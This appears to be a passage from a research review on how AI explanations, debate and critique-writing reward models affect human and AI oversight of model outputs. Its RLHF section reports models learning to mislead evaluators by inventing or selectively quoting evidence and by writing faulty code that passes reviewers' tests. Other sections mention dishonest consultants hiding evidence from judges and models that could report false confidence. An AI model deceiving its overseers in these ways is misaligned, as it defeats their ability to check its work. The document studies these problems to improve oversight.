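The paper's figures only partly support its abstract, which describes traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative, and two-sided explanations as the only kind that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Sensitivity (d′) was about the same with traces as with two-sided arguments. The two differed more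 clearly in the criterion (c), since traces made people more lenient and two-sided arguments did not.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so the difference in d′ between any two groups has a standard error of around 0.25. The main results are also reported without significance tests. Acceptance of wrong answers was seven points lower with two-sided arguments, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

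People's ratings of the explanations give better evidence of persuasion. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they didn't. The paper's other figures imply that the answer was right about 55% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. A trace that seemed helpful was therefore only a slight sign that the answer was right, but people treated it as a strong one. With two-sided arguments, acceptance differed by only nine percentage points between the helpful and unhelpful cases. Some of the effect may arise because people who already believe an answer are more inclined to call its trace helpful.

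User satisfaction is evidently a poor way to choose between displays. People rated one-sided explanations helpful most often (83% of the time) and traces least often (56.5%). They were asked whether the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but the model that wrote the one-sided explanations had no part in producing the answers.

Two-sided arguments may also make people who don't need them less accurate. When people said they already knew the answer to a problem, they judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% of the time with two-sided arguments. When they had no idea how to solve it, the figures were 46.7% and 56.7%. The first comparison is based on few judgments, since most people did not know most of the answers.

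### Neutral wording was persuasive enough

If explanations persuade too well, an obvious response is to tone them down. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much tone matters. They gave 320 people tables of facts about adults or students and asked them to predict whether each adult earned more than a certain income or whether each student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time, and some also saw explanations in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction in all three styles.

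The researchers had expected more persuasive text to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = .44). Only the neutral explanation led people to follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did (p = .03). The mildly persuasive text had a slightly weaker, non-significant effect. Reliance declined with the extreme version, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off.

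The AI was usually right, so following it more often should have helped a little, but it didn't. An exploratory analysis suggests that this was because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. People who read explanations seem to have become worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The persuasive versions may have been slightly worse than the neutral one in this respect. About 23% of people who read them were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31% of those who saw neutral text or none, but this difference was not significant.

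The explanations also added little, because GPT-4o made its predictions from the same facts that people could see in the table. One student, for example, was 17, studied for five to ten hours a week, had never failed a class and had missed school twice. An explanation could help people decide how much each fact mattered, but it gave them no new evidence, so anyone who treated it as a second opinion would be counting the same facts twice.

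Explanations sometimes raise accuracy. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people judging the fat content of food with an AI's help were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% without (p = .02). They also trusted the AI more with explanations, so some of the gain may have come from agreeing with it more often. Only 19 people saw the AI's recommendations without explanations.

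### False verdicts with an argument attached

In the experiments above, the explanations supported whatever answer the AI had given. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied text that justifies a falsehood. Their 589 participants each made 20 judgments about whether news headlines were true.

Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. An AI's wrong verdicts also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more when they came with a deceptive explanation than when they came without one.

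People found logically invalid explanations less credible, so these deceived them less. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to recognise bad logic could protect them. But a logical explanation can still be false. Suppose an AI argues that a headline about shops selling a certain drug must be false, because the government banned the drug last year and shops can't legally sell banned drugs. The reasoning may look sound even if the ban never happened, so a reader would have to look up the ban to check.

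### How training can reward persuasion

An AI can learn to write convincing defences of wrong answers even if nobody wants it to. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model gets a higher reward for outputs that people approve of, or that a reward model predicts they would. Suppose a model is right on a share a of questions, and that people accept a share H of its right answers and a share F of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is then

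aH + (1 − a)F.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and people accept 80% of its right answers (H) and 40% of its wrong ones (F). They then approve 60% of its answers overall. The model could raise this to 72% by becoming right on 80% of questions, or by getting people to accept 64% of its wrong answers without becoming more accurate. Approval alone cannot distinguish these two changes, and on hard questions the second may be easier to learn.

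Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to judge each output. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

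On the reading questions, the trained models sometimes invented or selectively quoted evidence for a wrong answer. On the programming problems, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the tests people thought to run. The time limits made these errors harder to catch. Reviewers with an hour per program might have done better, but many overseers also have only minutes.

Palod and colleagues suspect that something similar made the one-sided explanations in their experiment persuasive, because developers train models to satisfy users. They didn't compare models before and after such training, so they can't confirm this.

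### When there is no right answer

Many decisions that people make with AI have more than one reasonable answer. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the usual assumption that an AI agent does the work while the expert still makes the important choices. The accompanying paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tests that assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate cause from coincidence.

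Each specialist spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four analytical decisions and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. For example, the specialists could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and could weight farms equally or by production.

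A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision, and participants didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article on the trial, reports that the agent was instructed to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. This means they chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. KIberblick reports that even those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

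The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = .069). But the earlier choices affected the result. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned positions on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

The trial measures how much of the decision came from the agent. This is different from overreliance, because neither option was wrong and a participant who agreed with the agent had not made a mistake. For the same reason, d′ has no meaning here, since it requires right and wrong answers.

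Accepting a defensible suggestion may do little harm when one undecided analyst does it, but the risk grows when many analysts use the same agent. When the agent had no assigned position, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If ten teams each follow those suggestions, their results may agree mainly because they used the same agent, but a reader could take them for ten independent confirmations. A reviewer who checks each analysis for errors wouldn't notice this.

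The trial doesn't show that the agent's arguments caused the deference, because no group received the recommendations without the arguments. Participants may have gone along with the first reasonable suggestion. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before they had taken a position, and in 39% they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Nearly a third of participants had at most two years of experience in analysis, and all were new to the subject matter. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

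### Reasons that people can challenge later

Defenders of written reasons can reply that these experiments stop too early, because an explanation that misleads its first reader may still help someone else find the mistake later. Suppose the loan officer from the opening example accepts the AI's claim that existing debts take 45% of the applicant's income. If the bank sends that reason to the applicant, who knows that the car loan is paid off, the applicant can dispute it, whereas a risk score of 72 would give them nothing specific to dispute.

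Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues likewise argue in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) that people who report illegal content with an AI's help must be able to understand, challenge and revise its reasoning. This is a good argument for keeping the AI's reasons on record, but it doesn't require showing them to the first decision-maker. In the MIT Solve experiment, screeners overrode fewer of the AI's mistaken rejections when they could read its rationale. The programme could show screeners only the verdict and save the rationale for applicants who appeal, though none of the experiments here tested this.

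People who later read a justification also need to know where its reasons came from. In the Anthropic trial, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Someone reading their justifications would take the reasons to be the expert's own and have no cause to ask what the agent had left out.

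KIberblick recommends that teams record which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones a person examined. Before signing an analysis, Turner would want to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under other choices. Both suggestions would give a later reader more to challenge than a polished defence of the chosen option.

The reason given for an answer may also not be the real one. In the exam study, the one-sided explanations came from a model that had not produced the answers. Refuting such an explanation removes the stated support for an answer, but it doesn't show what went wrong in the system that produced the answer.

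### Arguments on both sides

According to KIberblick, Anthropic's researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". They suggest that agents could instead give the best argument for every option, or ask for the person's view first. Sekwenz and colleagues tested something close to the first suggestion on a task with right answers.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and a report must explain why the content is illegal. Researchers built a mock social network with 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law, and asked 450 participants to find those two and choose the legal provision each one violated. A third had no AI help. Another third saw one recommended provision with a rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with no recommendation.

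For each participant with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. In the two-sided display, the AI counted as wrong if it gave stronger supporting arguments for an incorrect provision than for the others.

| | One recommendation with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
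| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Two-sided arguments produced a large and statistically significant improvement when the AI was wrong. The small loss when it was right could be chance, but the study could not rule out a real one. If both differences are real, and a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the two displays lead to the same accuracy when

28(1 − a) = 4.7a,

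or when a is about 86%. Below that, people choose the right provision more often with two-sided arguments. Above it, they do so more often with a single recommendation, which is also faster. Sekwenz and colleagues similarly suggest reserving two-sided help for uncertain or high-risk cases, such as those where the AI's confidence is low.

The benefit was largest for near misses, where the AI favoured a provision close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. These mistakes also misled people most when they saw a single recommendation. When the AI favoured a completely irrelevant provision, people more often noticed the mistake even without two-sided help. The paper describes an advantage for every kind of error, but its estimates imply roughly none for irrelevant provisions (an odds ratio of 10.96 × 0.07, or about 0.8).

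Two-sided arguments also failed to reduce two other problems. When the AI favoured an overly broad provision, 91.7% of people with two-sided arguments chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of people with a single recommendation, though the difference was not significant. When the AI favoured an irrelevant provision, almost nobody used the option to send the case elsewhere as out of scope (0% with two-sided arguments and 4.5% with a recommendation). The researchers think the interface or their measure may explain why so few people used it with either display.

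People's own written reasons did not improve either. Two trained coders rated the reasons on criteria such as coverage of the legal requirements and depth of reasoning, and found no reliable differences between the three groups. Two-sided arguments helped people choose the right law but did not help them explain their choice, and a report must include an explanation that others can assess.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the opposing arguments. The one-sided display highlighted a recommended provision, while the two-sided display highlighted none, so people may have done better simply because they had no verdict to follow. In the DeepMind study, people also did best with evidence and no verdict, and seeing a full case for each side had no clear benefit. The exam study kept the AI's answer on screen in every group, so it better isolated the effect of opposing arguments,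 but 25 people per group were too few to measure that effect precisely. A larger experiment could show everyone the same recommendation, then give some people only supporting arguments and others arguments on both sides.

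## Judging a debate between two AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for and against an answer and can reply to each other's claims before the judge decides. In most experiments since 2023, people have judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing one AI argue for one side. When researchers tracked changes of mind, much of the advantage came from people who already had the right answer and kept it. None of the experiments compared a debate with the much simpler alternative of showing people the AI's answer and its confidence.

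### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a typical procedure. The judge reads a question with two possible answers and gives each a probability of being correct. Each debater writes an opening statement for its assigned answer without seeing the other's. The judge can then comment or ask questions, and the debaters reply in turn. After every round, the judge updates the probabilities and decides whether to continue.

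In the loan example from the opening section, the system arguing for refusal would have to explain away the car-loan payment in the March statement, and the loan officer could judge how convincing the explanation was.

Debate relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If so, a debater does best by making claims that survive attack, and a judge can give some credit to a claim that the opponent failed to refute. The judge's decisions could also serve as rewards in training, an approach that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests with AI judges. But the true argument may be too complicated for the judge to follow, and Michael and colleagues warn that their debaters may not have discovered every dishonest tactic.

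Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single AI. They normally make this consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

### Stories the judge could not read

Early results were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading-comprehension questions. Debates of one or two turns did not make judges significantly more accurate, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). The one-turn display in the DeepMind fact-checking study had no clear benefit either.

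Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the website marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = .04).

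A lone consultant could hide evidence from the judge. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a key passage from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could quote that passage. Mistakes in debates had other causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater used the evidence poorly, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

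When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated its quotations and seldom responded to its opponent's points. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved AI debates by having GPT-4 Turbo generate 16 versions of each argument and a model pick the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. People were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who read a finished transcript.

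In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, which argue without an opponent, made them less accurate. Selecting for persuasiveness strengthened the case for the truth more than the case against it, but only in debates.

Both studies depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell.

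### Judges who already have a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a topic on which people were more likely to have opinions already than on a science-fiction story they hadn't read. They recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o argued one side or both over three rounds, with access to reference sources.

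Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. By the end, people with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Sceptics improved with both, and the difference of about five points between the two methods could be due to chance (p = .2). The published version of Rahman and colleagues' paper adds human judgments of climate claims and reports an advantage for debate of 4% to 10% across the two subjects.

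People with mainstream views who began with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the consultant argued against it, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific subjects that most people know little about and wrote a true statement and a plausible false one for each question. For a question about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned them, and the false one was that it dropped its research because such flights weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The debaters had no hidden text to quote, but they could remind people of things they half knew. In the debate on supersonic flights, one side pointed out that Concorde began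 commercial service in 1976.

The study collected 507 human judgments in five conditions, including 92 after an ordinary debate and 80 after a consultancy. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Right answers abandoned | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
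| Average confidence before and after (0 to 100) | 57 → 73 | 58 → 68 |

The improvement with debate was significant (p = .028). Debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did, but it did better because fewer people gave up a right answer. The same was true of the people with mainstream views in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Both procedures turned a wrong answer into a right one in about 15% of sessions, but consultancy turned a right answer into a wrong one in 22.9% and debate in 8.6%.

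This protection matters because someone who drops a right answer when a consultant argues against it has accepted an AI's mistake. It does little for people who are wrong from the start. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who began with a false belief about the wider subject went from 20% to 44% accuracy after a debate, which was a large improvement but still left most of them wrong.

The overall figure of 57.6% is also modest. With 92 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so they did not clearly do better than chance. They had started below 50%, probably because the researchers designed the false statements to be plausible.

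### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it will be right only half the time. Most AI systems that people consult are right more often, and they argue for their own answer.

Rahman and colleagues' results show how much this matters. When their subgroups are combined, judges were right 83.9% of the time if the consultant was right and 37.4% if the consultant was wrong. For a consultant who is right in a share a of cases, the judges' accuracy would be

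83.9a + 37.4(1 − a),

which equals debate's 70.1% when a is about 70%. With a more accurate AI than that, consultancy would give higher overall accuracy than debate, if people reacted to its arguments in the same way. For the human consultants in Michael and colleagues' study, who deceived judges 40% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer, a similar calculation puts the break-even point at about 86%.

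Debate would still catch more errors. Its judges did not know which answer the AI itself favoured, so they would reject about 70% of the AI's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. Under consultancy, judges would reject 37% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. Sensitivity (d′) is therefore about 1.1 for debate and 0.7 for consultancy. The criterion (c) is about −0.7 for consultancy and zero for debate, where neither answer is presented as a recommendation.

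Consultancy also differs from debate in two ways, because the judge hears only one side and nobody rebuts it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these differences with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads arguments for both answers but neither advocate sees the other's. Double consultancy was the strongest of that paper's baselines. None of the multi-round experiments with human judges described here included it, so they can't show whether people benefit from the rebuttals or just from hearing both sides.

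A more realistic comparison is open consultancy, in which an AI consultant chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so their sensitivity was about zero. When an opponent argued back, the judges did slightly worse when the consultant was right and much better when it was wrong.

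With human judges, open consultancy has been hard to improve on. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had 192 people discuss difficult questions with a language model that was right 75% of the time alone. People who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had copied its answers. Those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. In an extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that these arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

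### Research that confirms the AI's answer

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people 48 questions each on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, people saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also saw GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up.

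The suggestions did not improve people's accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. One participant reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. But failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence if the person doesn't know where to look. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

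A debate could help here because the opponent has a reason to point out the contradiction. But judges in the multi-round human experiments did not know which answer the AI would give on its own. A loan officer usually would know, and might read the debate looking for reasons to agree with that answer. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing oversight procedures on people who have already seen the AI's answer.

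### Votes among judges

Carro and colleagues also examined whether several judges do better than one. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Group members did not speak to each other before voting. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, these figures rose to 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the highest final accuracy for human judges in the study, but it represents only two more correct groups than the unweighted vote.

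An improvement from voting is what simple probability predicts. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three people judge independently and each is right 57.6% of the time, their majority vote is right 61.3% of the time. When each person is right less than half the time, voting makes the result worse because it reinforces the common mistake. In groups where most people began with a false belief about the subject, the weighted vote after the debate was right 44% of the time, compared with 86% in the other groups.

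Talking in groups after reading a debate did not make people more accurate. Accuracy was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Discussion could even make AI judges less accurate. The researchers instructed some of these judges to begin with true beliefs and others with false ones. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges that used a mix of models and did not have to agree improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses, so their votes are not really independent.

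### AI systems as judges

The human results do not carry over reliably to AI judges. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. When only the debaters could read the text, judges did better with debate than without it, but not better than when they read the text themselves. On other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone.

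Carro and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they gave their debates to AI judges without instructing them to hold any particular belief.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Most of these models probably knew the relevant facts from their training, so the true argument added little to what they knew, but the false one could still mislead them. That would also explain why people, who knew less, benefited more.

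### What a transcript adds to a number

None of these studies had a group that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so nobody has directly measured what a debate transcript adds to a number. Michael and colleagues' scoring rule allows a rough comparison. Judges earned

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there earns −1. The average was −0.89 for debates between people, −1.24 for consultancies with people, and −1.20 for debates between AI systems. By this rule, only the debates between people were worth the judge's time.

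Now suppose that an AI reports 69% confidence in every answer and is right 69% of the time. A judge who adopts that figure without any discussion earns, on average,

0.69 log₂(0.69) + 0.31 log₂(0.31) ≈ −0.89,

the same as in the average human debate. The debate judges were right much more often (84% of the time), but they lost points for continuing and for mistakes they had been very sure of. The penalty for each extra round was the researchers' choice, and an overseer for whom errors are expensive would value the debate more highly.

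The comparison also assumes that the AI reports its confidence honestly. In Khan and colleagues' study, a language model that read the story and answered directly was right 92.5% of the time, so an overseer who accepted its answers would probably have beaten the 88% that people achieved by judging debates. But a model that had learned to deceive could report high confidence in a false answer, and the overseer would have nothing to check beyond the number itself. A debate transcript at least contains quotations the overseer can verify and an opponent's objections.

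A debate also produces a useful number, the judge's confidence. Khan and colleagues found that people who were at least 75% sure after reading a debate were right 94% of the time, and they were that sure on 65% of the questions. An organisation could accept those decisions and send the rest to a second judge. In Carro and colleagues' study, however, judges who reported a confidence of at least 75 were right only 74% of the time.

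The main drawback of a debate is the time it takes to read. A 900-word transcript takes almost four minutes, and the screeners at MIT Solve had two and a half minutes per decision. Rahman and colleagues' sessions, in which people also questioned the AI, took about 11 minutes each. Since asking questions did not improve accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment, reading a finished transcript may be a better use of a judge's time than questioning the AI.

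More checking can also lead people to reject true claims. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who questions a single AI about one part of its claim at a time and rejects the claim at the first failed check. Every extra check makes a false claim more likely to fail, but gives the person another chance to reject a true one. If a true claim passes each check 98% of the time, it passes ten in a row only about 82% of the time.

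Judges can also end a debate too early. In Michael and colleagues' study, some judges decided after a single round. Others changed their minds and ended the debate at once, so nobody could respond to their new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

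## Training a model on a number, with or without an argument first

In the experiments so far, a person or an AI overseer decided whether to accept each output. When developers use AI judgments to train other models, the score goes to a training algorithm instead. The model makes many attempts at a task, a judge or reward model gives each attempt a number, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Most such algorithms use only the number, so an argument can help only by influencing the judge before it gives a score. In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, a critic's argument made the score harder to game, but critics can also mislead the judge.

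### From choices to scores

People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each one a mark, so developers train reward models on such choices. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points means 95%.

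As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model, which converts its internal state into a single number. If people preferred A, training tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(r_A − r_B).

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.31. Each training step raises r_A and lowers r_B in proportion to 1 − σ(r_A − r_B). This factor is about 0.27 when the scores are in the right order and 0.73 when they are reversed, so mistakes lead to bigger corrections.

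Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the method doesn't assume human values are a single number. The score stands in for whatever people considered when they compared the answers.

### Which fault to mend

Suppose a judge marks two answers out of 10 for accuracy and clarity. The first gets 9 and 3, and the second gets 3 and 9, so both average 6. The first needs clearer writing and the second needs its facts corrected, but an algorithm that receives only the averages treats them alike. The model could also raise the first answer's average to 6.5 by gaining two points for clarity and losing one for accuracy, which would be a bad trade in medical advice.

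The model can still improve by trial and error. If another attempt gets 9 for both, its higher average makes similar answers more likely. But the model has to produce that attempt by chance, because a 6 doesn't show what to change.

Some information also disappears when the algorithm compares attempts. A widely used algorithm called GRPO generates a group of attempts at the same task and calculates an advantage for each:

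(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that if developers add several marks together before calculating advantages, many different combinations of marks produce the same advantages. In a two-attempt example from *GDPO* (2026), the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the better attempt leads by one point or two. *GDPO* instead applies the formula to each mark separately and then adds the results. An attempt that wins on both marks then gets +1.41, while one that wins on one and ties on the other gets +0.71.

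This remedy doesn't help with the two answers above. Their advantages are +0.71 and −0.71 for accuracy and −0.71 and +0.71 for clarity, so both totals are zero. A written comment such as "correct, but the third paragraph is hard to follow" would identify the fault.

### Reward models that write a critique first

A generative reward model reads two answers, writes a critique comparing them, then names the better one. A scalar reward model gives each answer a score without writing anything. Writing a critique could help because the model can work through the details before it decides.

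Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared generative and scalar reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which test how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Their best generative model, which they describe as state of the art, scored lower on both tests than a scalar model reported earlier in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). That scalar model was trained on a large set of carefully selected comparisons.

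| Reward model | Type | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewarded for right verdicts | Generative | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewarded for right verdicts and good reasons | Generative | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | Scalar | 96.0% | 83.4% |

Another comparison has the same gap. In *Think Twice* (2025), a model that reasons in two rounds before deciding averaged 84.2% on three benchmarks, while the best scalar model it was compared with averaged 78.8%. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model averages 94.4% on the same three. Good training data can evidently make up for the lack of a critique.

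These models also started from different models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the critique. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) built its scalar models from a version of Llama, but critique-writing failed with that model, so its generative models started from one already trained to reason.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, made a fairer comparison by training one reward model of each type from the same small Llama model on the same data. The generative one was much better at picking the better answer, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers used each reward model to train another model.

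They blame developers' usual practice of using the probability that the reward model gives to its verdict as the reward. By the end of a critique, that probability is often close to 1, so a narrow win can earn about the same reward as a clear one. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found a related weakness in generative models. They did much worse at scoring answers separately than at choosing between them, because they often gave both answers the same score. The benchmark counts every tie as a mistake, which exaggerates the problem somewhat.

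Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead had the generative model compare attempts with each other, and rewarded each attempt for the number of comparisons it won. With four attempts, the rewards might be 3, 2, 1 and 0. This raised the trained model's result on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 35.8% to 41.3%. The critiques were useful in training, but the usual way of converting them into numbers had lost much of what made them useful.

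### Right verdicts with bad reasons

Developers usually reward a generative reward model for choosing the answer that people chose. With only two answers, a guess is right half the time, and when it is, training reinforces whatever critique came before it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues measured how many of human experts' reasons for a choice also appeared in a model's critique. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Experts rejected one set of ads partly because it exceeded 100 characters and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also rejected it. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none and instead praised the other set for its emojis and for a heading that said the ads were under 100 characters.

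Training reward models on verdicts alone made their reasons worse. The share of experts' reasons that appeared in the critiques fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, whereas also rewarding good reasons raised it to 37.2%. Under verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Both reward models learned to pick the right answer about equally well during training, so anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed the change in reasons.

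Better reasons also produced a better reward model. The researchers used each version to train another model, and the one trained with the version rewarded for its reasons scored 7 points higher on creative writing and 2 points higher on hard prompts.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used criticism in words as well as numbers. They trained a second model on human critiques to list the points that a good critique should cover. It then counts how many of these points the reward model's critique gets right (m), leaves out (u) or gets wrong (e), and calculates

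q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique with four points right, one missing and one wrong scores 8/11, or about 0.73. The reward model receives this score as a bonus only when its verdict is correct.

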